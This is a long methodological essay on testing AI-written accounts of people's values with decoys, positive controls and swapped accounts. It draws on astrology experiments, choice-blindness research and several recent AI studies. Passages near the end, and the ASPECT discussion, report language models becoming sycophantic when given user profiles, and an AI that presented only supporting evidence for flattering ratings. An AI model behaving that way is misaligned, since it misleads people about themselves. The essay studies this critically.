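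The German psychologist Suitbert Ertel reanalysed the figures in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (2009), counting a profile as recognised if the subject ranked it first or second. By that measure, 73% of the subjects and 68% of the control group succeeded, still not a significant difference (*p* = .28). Ertel blames the design, because Carlson chose the decoys at random without checking that they differed enough. An astrologer who withdrew complained that the profiles she received were often very similar. Ertel would also have used pairs, which are easier to compare than sets of three but would have required even more subjects.

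The format may have mattered more than either of these. A CPI profile is a graph of 18 scores with labels such as "capacity for status". Carlson gave the subjects a guide to reading it, but still listed trouble with the graph as a possible explanation. He also suggested that some subjects had avoided a profile because it was unflattering, that the CPI measures things people don't recognise themselves by, or that people can't recognise accurate descriptions of themselves. His experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The success of *Science versus the stars* counts against the last one, at least when the descriptions are simple enough.

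Carlson also asked subjects to judge each section of the astrologers' descriptions separately, much as Forer would have recommended. When he opened the first envelopes, he found that subjects had also ranked nearly every section of their favourite description first. He couldn't tell whether they had judged the sections independently, so he discarded these data. A researcher who wants separate judgements of the ten claims in Nora's account should probably mix those claims with claims from the decoys and show them one at a time.

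### An account that subjects ought to recognise

A laboratory that tests water for lead also tests a sample with lead added, called a positive control. If the test misses the lead in that sample, nobody should trust it when it finds none elsewhere. Carlson used the CPI profile as his positive control. Because the subjects hadn't clearly recognised it, he drew no conclusion from their failure to recognise the astrologers' descriptions.

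At Carlson's request, Harrison Gough, who wrote the CPI, searched the literature for any experiment showing that people could recognise accurate descriptions of themselves, and found none. Carlson concluded that until someone showed that people could do this, asking subjects to choose was a poor test of astrology. Even if subjects had picked the astrologers' descriptions, he would have wanted to know whether they could recognise the same kind of information from a reliable source. *Self Selection of Astrologically Derived Personality* (Marbell, Novak and colleagues, 1986) reported a favourable result after 24 women each chose among three profiles based on birth charts, and that result would need the same check.

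McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, thought Carlson should have been equally cautious about the other half of his experiment, in which astrologers tried to match birth charts to CPI profiles. The astrologers chose correctly 40 times out of 116, about what guessing would give, and Carlson took this as a clear refutation of astrology. McGrew and McFall pointed out that the subjects had also failed to pick out their own profiles. The astrologers might have failed for the same reason, such as unfamiliar terms. McGrew and McFall weren't defending astrology. In their own experiment, six astrologers matched 23 birth charts to detailed files on the same people, and the median astrologer got one right, the number expected by chance. Ertel's reanalysis of the choices made by Carlson's astrologers, counting first and second places together, gave a borderline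 result (*p* = .054). He considered this too weak to support astrology but enough to make Carlson's refutation untenable.

A study of value accounts needs a positive control for the same reason, but there is no definitive record of anyone's values to base one on. The nearest substitute is an account written from the subject's own answers. The researcher could ask Nora directly which of her values she would give up for which others, and have a writer turn her answers into an account. Some weeks later, Nora would try to pick it out from accounts the same writer had made from other subjects' answers.

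Standing and Keays (1986), in *Computer assessment of personality*, used a design that could be adapted for this. Sixty-four people marked which of 66 traits they had. Three weeks later, each rated one of four texts: their own list, another person's list, a computer-written profile based on their own list, or one based on another person's. A person's own list involves no interpretation, so if people can't tell theirs from someone else's, faulty interpretation can't be the cause. If they recognise the list but not the profile, something went wrong when the computer turned the list into a profile. In a study of values, the questionnaire account described earlier can serve the same purpose as the list, provided that it has its own decoys.

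The control should be as hard to recognise as a correct AI-written account would be. Carlson's study did not meet this standard because it compared graphs with prose. The astrologer Robert Currey makes a similar complaint about *Science versus the stars*, whose astrological summaries contained 29 statements while its personality summaries covered only five traits. In a value study, both accounts should have the same length, style and number of claims, and each should be equally similar to its decoys.

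| Dictated account | AI system's account | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | Recognised | Subjects can do the task, and the system's accounts fit their view of themselves |
| Recognised | Not recognised | The system's accounts are probably at fault |
| Not recognised | Not recognised | Nothing about the system |
| Not recognised | Recognised | Something has probably leaked, or the dictated accounts are badly written |

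The control also provides a scale for the AI system's result. Suppose that in line-ups of four, 60% of subjects pick out the account they dictated and 40% pick out the one written by the AI system. After allowing for lucky guesses, about 47% recognised their dictated account and 20% recognised the AI system's. The 20% is low compared with a perfect score, but it is a bit under half the rate subjects achieve with their own stated priorities.

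Currey raises another objection, which is harder to answer. He argues that people easily recognise a description that repeats their questionnaire answers, and that this doesn't show they can judge other kinds of description. A dictated account has this limitation. If Nora recognised hers, it would show that she remembers her stated priorities or would state them again, but those might not be her real ones.

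### Choice blindness

Some people will defend priorities they never stated. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), the Swedish psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard and asked them to mark how far they agreed with each moral statement. One statement was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic. The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper carrying some of the statements over versions with the opposite meaning. When a participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came away, leaving the participant's marks beside the reversed statements. The marks now indicated agreement with the opposite view.

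The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Two of the answers had been reversed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the reversals. Many then argued coherently for the position they had just rejected. Psychologists call this failure to notice the change "choice blindness".

The result weakens endorsement as evidence that an account is accurate. These people accepted a false report of their own moral opinions minutes after giving the real ones, because they believed the report was theirs. Someone judging an AI-written account of her values also believes it comes from her own answers, which she may have given weeks earlier.

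The survey result is less damaging to a decoy test, because participants saw only one version of each statement and had every reason to think they had agreed with it. In a near-miss test, Nora sees both versions, and nobody tells her which one reflects what she said. She might easily accept a reversed priority on its own and still reject it beside the correct one. It would be worth testing this by showing some subjects a single near-miss account and others the pair.

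People may miss reversals even on questions they care about. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), a follow-up by Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two colleagues, reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, in which the researchers secretly reversed some of people's answers about political issues. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the reversals. People who were more involved in politics were no better at correcting them, although people with stronger analytical skills were. Political involvement isn't the same as caring about a particular issue, but one would expect it to help.

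The participants' opinions also moved towards the false answers, and the change was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the answers, so part of the effect probably came from people persuading themselves.

A decoy test could therefore change the values it is meant to measure. If Nora reads that she would rather keep the peace, and thinks of reasons why that might be true, she may come to believe it. Researchers can reduce this risk by recording her priorities before she reads any account and asking for her reasons only after she has made all her choices. They should also ask about her priorities again a week or so later to check for a lasting change.

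### What people know better than their friends do

How accurately people judge themselves depends on the trait. In a 2010 study by the psychologist Simine Vazire, 165 people rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them too. Vazire compared the ratings with the participants' results on behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits. Their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as creativity, and all three groups judged extraversion about equally well.

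Vazire's explanation is that we judge our own traits like anxiety better than others do because they can't see our thoughts and feelings. She says our friends are better judges of our very desirable or undesirable traits because we have trouble being objective about them. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she also predicted that friends would be better judges of overt behaviour. But according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, self-ratings and ratings by people close to us are equally accurate for visible traits such as talkativeness, since even strangers can judge these well.

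Friends have biases of their own. Florida Tech's *373 Self-Report Accuracy* describes a meta-analysis of 150 studies, with over 33,000 participants, which found that people's average ratings of themselves matched those by family, friends and acquaintances, while strangers' ratings were less positive. Matching averages don't show that individuals are right about themselves, although the summary presents them as favourable evidence for self-reports. If half of us overrated our kindness by a point and the other half underrated it by a point, the average would be accurate even though everyone was wrong. Friends may also give higher ratings than strangers because they share some of our generosity towards ourselves, or because they see good qualities that strangers miss.

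According to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), self-knowledge depends on the context and can change. A 2026 review by Isabel Thielmann and colleagues concludes that it isn't a general skill, so a researcher can't apply a single insight score to every line of Nora's account.

Vazire's findings leave it unclear whether a person or her friends would judge her values more accurately. Values are hard to observe, which should give her the advantage, but people are also praised and blamed for their values, which should make her friends the better judges. I expect the answer to depend on the form of the claim.

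Nora may be a poor judge of the statement "Nora is honest" because it is nearly pure praise. Vanity is less likely to bias her judgment of "Nora would sooner tell a friend an unwelcome truth than keep the peace", because both options are admirable. If that is right, people should be better at judging their priorities than at judging whether they have a virtue, which would help near-miss tests. This needs testing before anyone relies on it, though, since the students in Nordvik and Stokkan's study were poor judges of their own altruism and tolerance.

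Values also differ from traits in what counts as a mistake. Vazire could compare ratings of anxiety with how people behaved in a test. But a man who says he values his health and never exercises may be wrong about his values, or he may just be failing to live up to them. Which is true depends partly on the value theory. If values are the motives that drive conduct, people are probably often mistaken about them. *10 Things You Don't Know about Yourself*, in Scientific American, lists our motives among the things that are often a mystery to us. If values are what a person would stand by after reflection, he has a much better claim to know them. The self-knowledge premise is therefore safer for some value theories than for others, so a system's builders should say which kind of theory they hold before asking subjects to judge its accounts.

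### When a subject rejects her account

Suppose Nora reads the near-miss pair and chooses the decoy, in which she keeps the peace. The system's account may be wrong about her, or she may be wrong about herself. The builders will be tempted to say that she is wrong, and sometimes they will be right. But if they can say this whenever a subject disagrees, no such test could count against their system.

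The reply has a drawback, which a numerical example shows. In a hypothetical study with line-ups of four accounts, subjects with insight always find a good account of themselves but guess when the account is bad, and all other subjects guess every time.

| Subjects with insight | How much likelier a correct choice is if the account is good | How much likelier a wrong choice is if the account is good |
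|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 times | 0.2 times |
| 20% | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |

If most subjects have insight into their own values, a wrong choice is strong evidence against the account. Builders can discount wrong choices by saying that few subjects have this insight, but then correct choices hardly support the account either. They can't consistently trust Nora's judgement only when she agrees with the system.

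Other evidence can help decide between the two replies in a particular case, starting with the dictated account. If Nora couldn't pick that one out either, her rejection of the system's account means little. If she picked it out easily, she at least understood the task and has a stable view of her priorities, so the builders need a more specific reason to think she is mistaken.

The system could also interview her again, on different topics, and write a new account without access to the old one. If the second account reverses the disputed priority, Nora's lack of insight can't explain the contradiction between the two accounts. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, because a system can make the same mistake twice.

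Other people can judge the accounts too. In *The Barnum Effect in a Computerized Rorschach Interpretation System* (Prince and Guastello, 1990), four psychiatrists rated real and bogus computer-written reports on 12 outpatients. For Nora, the judges could be three or four friends, who would read the near-miss pair without knowing which version the system wrote. She would have to agree to this, and the friend she quarrelled with would be an awkward choice. If her friends independently say that she is blunt, but she thinks that she keeps the peace, she probably has a blind spot. If they agree with her, the account is probably wrong. Friends are most useful on matters of praise and blame, where Vazire found them most accurate, and least useful on priorities that Nora has never acted on in front of them.

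The builders should commit themselves before anyone sees the results, for example by listing the claims they expect subjects to misjudge, with a reason for each, and stating what would make them give a claim up. For the claim about Nora's bluntness, they might say that they will count it as an error if she rejects it, most of her friends reject it and a second interview doesn't reproduce it. A real lack of insight should show up mainly in the listed claims. If subjects reject the other claims just as often, the builders have no good reason to blame the subjects. If Nora's friends and the second interview go against the claim, and the builders reply that her friends must be deceived too, the builders are no longer testing their theory.

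## Studies of AI-written accounts that used decoys

Researchers have only recently begun to test AI-written accounts of people against decoys, and their studies are small. *AI and My Values*, published by Bhada Yun, Renn Su and April Yi Wang in January 2026, is the closest to the design described above. Participants rated AI-written replies that were based on their own values, random values and values opposite to their own. A study of workplace communication used a generic decoy. Another study, of the values people show in their messages, used no decoys but asked subjects for their views before showing them anything, which guards against some of the same errors.

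### Replies written in the subject's name

Yun, Su and Wang recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Each chatted with a bot called Day, which posed as a friend and was not instructed to ask about values. On average, participants sent it 159 messages over 24 days. They also filled in a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which gives scores for 19 values, and wrote three questions they would ask to decide whether someone would suit them as a friend.

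A language model then answered five questions as if it were the participant. Everybody got the same two questions about society: what responsibility the wealthy have, and whether community or individual freedom matters more. The other three were the ones the participant had written. The model answered each question four times, using different information:

- For the chat reply, it had a profile of the participant that another model had drawn from the chats, with insights and shared memories.
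- For the questionnaire reply, it had only the participant's 19 scores.
- For the random reply, it had a random set of scores.
- For the opposite reply, it had instructions to reverse what the chats suggested about the participant while staying believable.

Participants rated the replies in random order and learned which was which only after rating all five sets. The table shows the mean "like me" ratings and the researchers' overall "alignment" score, which treats a rating of 1 as 0% and a rating of 6 as 100%.

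| Reply | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

An alignment of 77% means that the average rating was a little under 5 ("like me"), not that the model got 77% of a participant's values right. Replies based on random values scored 51%, so the meaningful result is the chat replies' lead of 26 percentage points, or 1.3 points on the rating scale. On the two shared questions, that lead was three to four times its standard error (treating the two sets of ratings as unrelated), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

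The overall scores weight the three columns equally, although the last column covers three of the five questions. Weighting all five questions equally would lower the opposite replies' score to 31% and change the other scores by about a point at most.

### What the replies gave away

Participants generally found the opposite reply easy to spot, and some remarked aloud during the blind ratings that it was "off". One said she would never say such things. An opposite account is already the easiest decoy to reject, and the model sometimes made it easier by writing it in a different register. In one printed set of replies about community and freedom, the chat, questionnaire and random replies all contain the word "gotta", while the opposite reply begins its case for freedom with "I would posit that individual liberty". The participant could have rejected that reply for its register alone, without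 considering whether she valued community or freedom more.

The opposite of a decent person's values may also put off nearly everyone. In the printed set about wealth, for example, the opposite reply says that society "can figure itself out". But participants didn't always see the opposite reply as an opposite. One gave both it and the chat reply a 6 because he saw no contradiction between them.

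The chat replies also contained clues. One participant noticed that hers mentioned national parks and a fear of heights, which made it "feel personal", and another recognised "the exact words" she used. Participants had also just spent about 20 minutes exploring a map of the topics they had discussed with Day, so these details were fresh in their minds. The researchers were studying how people react to an AI system that imitates them, so they had no reason to remove such details. But the details weaken the comparison as a test of whether people recognise their values, because participants could recognise a reply by its details instead, which the matching procedure is meant to prevent.

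The rating combined what a reply said with how it said it. The researchers did this deliberately because people in their pilot tests naturally judged both together. Participants commented on style more than on anything else, and one Italian speaker objected to clumsy slang. A reply's style could therefore raise or lower its rating whether or not it stated the right value.

People may interpret "like me" loosely, as one printed example shows. A participant wrote a question about Myers–Briggs type, a popular classification of people into 16 personalities. The chat reply guessed INFJ (the I stands for introvert), and she gave it a 6. The other three replies didn't name a type, and she gave them 3, 2 and 1. She was apparently the same participant who told the researchers that she is really an ENFJ, an extrovert, but that the guess was fair because Day had met her only in a chatroom. If so, she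 gave the top rating to a reply that was wrong about what she had asked.

The random replies were meant to express a definite ranking of values that belonged to nobody in particular. Participants sometimes gave them middling marks because they were "nice", or general enough to "encompass any kind of value". The replies were therefore partly generic accounts, which helps explain why they scored as high as 51%.

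### The best-matched comparison

The questionnaire and random replies are a fairer comparison because the same model wrote both from a list of 19 scores, with no personal details or favourite phrases to draw on. Participants still rated the questionnaire replies higher, at 4.64 against 3.60 over the five questions. This is the study's best evidence that people can recognise their own values in AI-written text. However, participants had reported those values themselves, so the result shows that a model can turn stated values into recognisable prose, which is easier than discovering them.

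Even this result has another explanation, because random scores differ from most people's scores as well as the participant's. Schwartz's research has found that people in many countries tend to rank kindness to those close to them high and power low, and random scores have no such tendency. In the printed set about wealth, the questionnaire reply says that the rich have a duty to help others, while the random reply says that helping is up to them as long as they follow the rules. Many strangers would also find the questionnaire reply more like themselves, so a participant who chose it might be recognising a typical person.

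The chat replies scored only 0.2 points higher than the questionnaire replies over the five questions, and slightly lower on wealth. With 20 people, this difference could easily be luck. The chat replies also included the participants' own details and way of speaking. If that raised their scores at all, the chats may have added nothing about the participants' values to what a 20-minute questionnaire had captured. A more favourable reading is that the model did about as well from small talk as from people's own statements of what they value.

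### Charts of values

In the last part of the study, participants compared radar charts, which show each value as a spoke of a wheel. One chart came from the participant's questionnaire, and the other from a model that read the chats and answered all 57 questions as the participant. The researchers made a reversed version of each chart by flipping the scores around the participant's average, so a value 2 points above the average became 2 points below it. Participants then made three blind choices: their questionnaire chart against its reverse, the AI's chart against its reverse, and the two unreversed charts against each other.

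Between the unreversed charts, 15 of the 20 people preferred the questionnaire's and five (25%) preferred the AI's. If all 20 had been guessing, 15 or more would have chosen the questionnaire's chart only about 2% of the time.

The researchers report no results for the two comparisons with reversed charts in the text or appendices. Those were the only chart comparisons that included a decoy, and they would have helped to interpret the finding that 25% of participants chose the AI's chart. If half the participants recognised their questionnaire chart and the other half couldn't make sense of either chart and guessed, an average of five people, or 25%, would choose the AI's chart. Such guessing would have shown up as participants failing to reject the reversed charts.

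Participants who chose the AI's chart gave other reasons. One had misread some of the questionnaire. Another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of a scale, and that she might answer more like the AI if she took the questionnaire again. The choices may not have been very stable. The researchers list one participant as preferring his questionnaire chart, yet they quote him as saying the AI's was "even better".

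They also compared the AI's answers directly with the participants' own. On average, 63.6% of the AI's answers were within one point of the participant's on the six-point scale. That sounds respectable, but two people answering at random would be that close 44% of the time. The results for individual values are more revealing:

| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Forming one's own opinions | 74.6% | 0.01 |
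| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AI came close to most people's answers about forming their own opinions, presumably because nearly everyone rates this highly. It had almost no ability to tell who rated it higher than others did. It was further off on humility but much better at telling people apart. In Cronbach's terms, the first result is mostly stereotype accuracy, and the second includes some of the differential accuracy that a value account needs. (All these percentages are exact multiples of 1/63. With three questions per value, that implies 21 sets of answers, so somebody outside the 20 seems to have got into the calculation.)

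In the study's most favourable result, 18 of the 20 participants agreed that the map of topics from their chats represented their values accurately. This part of the study used no decoys, so nobody saw a map of someone else's chats.

### Generic responses at work

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (March 2026) is about how people communicate rather than what they value, but its test has the same structure. Twenty employees of one large organisation exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and messages. A language model searched these for evidence of 23 features of communication, such as talkativeness and humour, and used what it found to fill in a questionnaire about each employee. The employees filled in the same questionnaire about themselves.

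Each employee then read ten imagined work situations and ranked three unlabelled responses to each. The profiled response used the AI's ratings of the employee, the self-report response used the employee's own ratings, and the generic response used neither. The researchers put the employee's real teams and tools into the situations, and all three responses drew on the same situation. This was a good precaution because a familiar project name couldn't by itself reveal the profiled response.

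The profiled response came first in 85 of 200 rankings (42.5%), the generic one in 65 (32.5%) and the self-report one in 50 (25%). If the employees had chosen at random, each would have come first about a third of the time.

However, only the profiled response drew on snippets of the employee's own messages and meetings, so it may have won because the model had examples of the employee to imitate, whether or not its ratings were right. The self-report response did worse than the generic one, so questionnaire ratings alone don't seem to have helped. The researchers argue that they couldn't separate the snippets from the AI's ratings, because the model had based its ratings on such evidence. But they could have withheld the snippets when the model wrote the response, or supplied them for the self-report response too.

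The employees also had two ways to learn what to look for. Before ranking the responses, they had reviewed the AI's ratings with quotations from their own data. After ranking each set, they could choose to see which response was which. Someone who did this in the first situation might have recognised the profiled style in the next nine.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The profiled response ranked significantly higher than the self-report response, but not significantly higher than the generic one. The reported test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 200 rankings as independent.

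The employees also rated the responses from 1 to 5. The profiled response averaged 3.33 and the generic one 3.09, a difference of 0.24 that the researchers report as just significant (*p* = .045). Their statistical model allowed for some employees rating more generously than others, but assumed that the profile had the same effect on everyone's ratings. A separate analysis found that this effect varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.94. With 20 people, that variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of about 0.21, so a difference of 0.24 could easily be due to chance.

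The researchers classified ten employees as preferring the profiled response, four as preferring the generic one, two as preferring the self-report one, and four as having no clear preference. One employee who preferred the generic response said the profiled one was trying to be personal but was "the wrong personal". The employee compared it to a mask moulded badly to your face, which is deeply uncomfortable, while a generic Halloween mask is fine.

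### Moving toward the AI's rating

The employees saw no decoys when they reviewed their profiles. They saw the AI's ratings beside their own, with quotations and an explanation for each AI rating. The AI's ratings weren't very accurate by the employees' own standard, differing from their self-ratings by an average of 1.39 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If the self-ratings were spread evenly over the scale, a system that always answered 3 would have been off by only 1.2 points on average.

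Employees moved toward the AI's rating in 73 of 411 reviews (about 18%). They adopted its rating in 31 and chose one between its rating and their own in 42. They rejected its rating in another 142. The researchers warn that these counts are approximate, and elsewhere they report that employees sought a middle ground in 99 reviews.

Some of the changes were probably corrections. One employee saw a record of a tense exchange and remembered feeling uneasy at the time. But the AI presented only evidence that supported its own assessments, and its errors were often flattering. It overrated the employees' preciseness by an average of 1.69 points. One employee reconsidered after reading examples of their own well-organised messages, saying "maybe I'm just a little harsh on myself".

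A decoy could show how much of this movement was due to the AI being right. For a few features, the researchers could display a deliberately wrong rating, with the most persuasive quotations the model could find for it. If employees moved toward the wrong ratings just as often, their movement toward the real ones would be no evidence of accuracy. (This would involve deception, so the employees would need a careful debriefing.)

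### Asking subjects before showing them anything

Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (September 2026), in *Value Faces*, avoided this problem by recording subjects' views first. In their study, 18 people with a median age of 19.5 uploaded 79 chat logs, each from one relationship or group. A language model rated how strongly the person showed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation. The system combined these ratings into a separate profile for each relationship, so someone might score higher on achievement with a boss than with friends.

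Before seeing any profile, each participant responded to up to ten statements of the form "I show more [value] toward [one person or group] than [another]". Their non-neutral responses agreed with the system on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time.

That figure should be compared with 50%. The researchers randomised the order of the two relationships in each statement, so participants saw either the system's claim or its reverse, with no indication of which. A participant who agreed with everything would have matched the system only about half the time. This design is quite close to testing near-miss accounts one claim at a time, although the participants never read an account.

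Recording participants' views before they see any AI-written text is in some respects a better safeguard than a decoy, because they answer before they can be charmed by the text, spot familiar phrases in it or be persuaded by its explanations. One participant noticed that some of the system's results were "completely opposite" to his earlier answers, but after reading the conversations and the system's notes on them, he said he couldn't dispute its logic. If the researchers had asked only for his final opinion, they would have counted him as agreeing with the system all along.

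But recording views first doesn't protect against claims that are true of nearly everyone. Many students probably show more ambition to a supervisor than to their friends. A system that knew only which audience was the supervisor and which was the friends could predict this, and most participants would agree with it. To measure how much this contributed to the 71.2%, the researchers could give strangers the same statements, with labels such as "supervisor" and "group of friends", and ask them to guess the participants' answers. Swapped accounts would address this problem more directly.

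The 71.2% also applies only to statements based on the largest differences the system found. The researchers chose these because they reasoned that people can't reliably judge small differences in how they come across. That is sensible, but it means the figure doesn't describe a typical line of a profile. Even for these statements, more than a quarter of the non-neutral answers contradicted the system.

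Koo and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a swap, with a computer program as the judge. Using only value ratings, the program matched conversations it had not yet seen to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. The participant's other relationships acted as decoys, so the profiles capture some difference between relationships. That difference may partly come from the topics discussed. One participant, who belonged to a group for speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), thought his achievement rating was high there because of what the group talked about. Because a program made the matches, the result doesn't show that anyone recognised a profile as theirs.

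Researchers can easily combine this safeguard with decoys. Suppose Nora answers questions about her priorities before the system writes anything about her. A computer can then compare her answers with the claims in her account and in every other subject's account. If her answers fit her own account best, the system has captured something particular to her self-image. This test doesn't require Nora to read any AI-written text or a stranger to read her account. It would be a useful check on a line-up, but it wouldn't replace one for longer prose accounts, because much of their meaning is hard to reduce to scored claims.

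### What studies this small support

These studies best support the conclusion that people prefer AI-written replies based on their own data to replies based on random or reversed values. The differences in *AI and My Values* are large enough that 20 participants are enough to establish them for similar people. It is much less clear why the participants had that preference, for the reasons already given.

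The percentages are very imprecise. When five out of 20 people prefer the AI's chart, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who prefer it runs from about 9% to 49%.

The samples were also unusual. Two consisted mainly of young, educated people who were comfortable with technology, recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, and everyone in the third worked for a single employer. Friends and acquaintances may judge a researcher's system more kindly than strangers would. People in their early twenties may also have less settled values, so 50-year-olds might be better at recognizing their own accounts. Nobody has tested this with AI-written accounts.

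More participants would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't make opposite replies sound less stilted or random ones sound more like a real person.

### The missing swap

None of these studies asked participants to pick out their own account from other people's, and no other published study of AI-written value accounts appears to have done so. The value-card study of 500 Americans had the materials for such a test but asked participants a different question.

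Research on digital twins and user simulators, AI systems meant to respond as a particular person would, raises a similar question. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* cites a project that used interviews to simulate more than 1,000 people and reproduce their survey answers and behaviour. Researchers can run a swap on that kind of data by checking whether each simulation predicts its own person better than it predicts others. The result would be useful, but it would show how well a simulation predicts someone's answers, not whether that person recognises an account as their own.

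A swap would be easy to add to the existing designs. All 20 participants in *AI and My Values* received chat replies to the same two questions, one about wealth and one about community and freedom. The researchers could show each participant their own reply to a question beside four other people's, after removing details such as the national parks and giving all five the same style. These decoys would come from real people's values, so none would be as odd as a random set of values or as cold as an opposite one. In the workplace study, researchers could similarly use a colleague's profile to write responses to an employee's situations, leaving snippets out of all the responses.

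Yun, Su and Wang could run a first version of a decoy test without recruiting anyone, by correlating each AI chart with the questionnaires of the other 19 participants. They report an overall correlation of about 0.58 between the AI's value scores and the participants' own. If the correlations with other participants averaged 0.55, nearly all of that agreement would come from values that the participants share, whereas an average of 0.2 would mean that the AI had learned a good deal about individuals from a few weeks of casual conversation.

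## Accounts that beat the decoys and are still wrong

Suppose a researcher runs the missing swap with 40 people. Strangers can't tell which accounts are real, and 30 of the 40 subjects pick their own from a line-up of four, where guessing would give ten. No published study of value accounts has a result this good. But the account of Nora, one of the 30, could still be wrong about her in ways that careful matching wouldn't reveal.

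### An account of the person she wants to be

Nora admires blunt people, but suppose she usually keeps quiet to spare her friends' feelings and remembers the quarrel over the expenses vividly because it was unlike her. She told the story with some pride, and the system wrote that she would rather tell a friend an unwelcome truth than keep the peace. She picks that account because it describes the person she would like to be.

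Nora won't prefer a swapped account, which describes somebody else's ideal, to this one. She won't prefer the kinder near-miss account either, because she is prouder of her bluntness than of her tact. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) makes the general point that personalization turns flattery from generic to "individually meaningful".

Some language models flatter people more when they know something about them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 students at American colleges. They had five models give advice on personal disputes, with and without information about each student. When given a short memory profile of the student, three models became less willing to say that the person asking had done anything wrong. The measure of flattering agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for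 Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement when a model should object. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of a different person had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were imaginary, and both experiments concern how models reply to people rather than how they describe them. Still, a system that writes a value account has far more information about the person than one paragraph.

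A more perceptive system also won't necessarily flatter less. In a second test, Jain and colleagues asked students how closely a model's explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Access to the chats brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could work out those views. If the same holds for values, a system that understands Nora better will also be better able to please her.

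People sometimes question a flattering description of themselves. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build AI agents that would answer questions about household energy as the participants would. The process began with a written description of each person, including their values. One man, whose description called him environmentally responsible, remarked that "whether I really am is another matter". Another participant supported a rule partly because it would stop people from sitting and watching television all day, but when the agent answered the same question with concern for households that would struggle, the participant said it had "captured everything that I would want". Fell suggests that people may endorse an answer because it shows them as they would like others to see them.

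The best fix is to ask people separately how they would like to live. Before the interview, Nora could rank a list of priorities twice, once as she thinks she lives by them and once as she would like to. For any priority where the rankings differ, the researcher writes a near-miss pair, with one version matching how she would like to live and the other how she thinks she does, and asks her which describes how she has acted over the past year. If the system's version matches how she would like to live and she rejects it, the researcher has found that the system's account was flattering.

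Builders can also test the system without relying on anyone's self-knowledge. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes exaggerated claims about a user's values that invite the assistant to agree. The equivalent for a value account would be a scripted interview in which an actor boasts that she is candid but describes three occasions when she kept quiet. A good system should detect the discrepancy, although discrepancies in real interviews are subtler than scripted ones.

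Neither repair helps if Nora sincerely believes she is already the person she wants to be, because her two rankings will then be the same. Researchers would have to check the account against her friends' judgments or her conduct. If values are what a person would stand by after reflection, her wish to be candid may be one of her values. In that case the account needs only a change of wording, from "you would sooner tell" to "you want to be someone who tells".

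### An account that repeats what she said

Even after editors remove Nora's phrases and the events of her life from an account, the content of what she said remains. If she told the interviewer that family comes before work, then "You put your family before your career" only rephrases her statement. She will recognise it, but it adds nothing to what she said, and if she was mistaken, the account repeats the mistake.

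An account can also beat the decoys because it repeats some of what the person said, even if its other claims are invented. Suppose a participant's account makes ten claims, of which four restate what she said and six were inferred by the system. She may recognize the account in a line-up from those four alone, so her choice wouldn't test the other six.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models invent such claims. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 imaginary people and set tasks such as writing the person's dating profile or choosing a birthday present. An AI judge then compared every claim about the person with the three facts. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims had inadequate support, and on average only about a quarter restated a fact. (A human who checked 400 of the claims agreed with the judge 95% of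 the time on whether the support was adequate.)

Those percentages would probably be lower after an hour's interview, because three facts are little to work with and some tasks, such as describing the person's apartment, almost required guessing. The judge also assessed whether claims were supported, not whether they were true, so a lucky guess counted against the model. The experiment still shows that models readily mix invented details with recalled ones, and a subject who judges whole accounts may not separate the two.

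To deal with repetition, researchers can test the account on new choices, such as 20 dilemmas on topics that never came up in the interview. Someone who has read only the account predicts Nora's answers, and Nora answers without seeing the predictions. Other readers predict her answers from swapped accounts. If her own account yields 14 correct predictions and the swapped accounts average 13, hers has added only one correct prediction, though 14 out of 20 would have looked impressive without the comparison.

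Fell's study shows how much approval and predictive accuracy can differ. Participants corrected their descriptions and compared their answers with their agent's on three energy scenarios. If the answers differed too much, Fell updated the description and ran the agent again. Ten of the 12 participants later agreed strongly that their agent represented their preferences well. On new scenarios, though, agreement between agents and their participants on whether to support each proposal ranged from complete to almost none.

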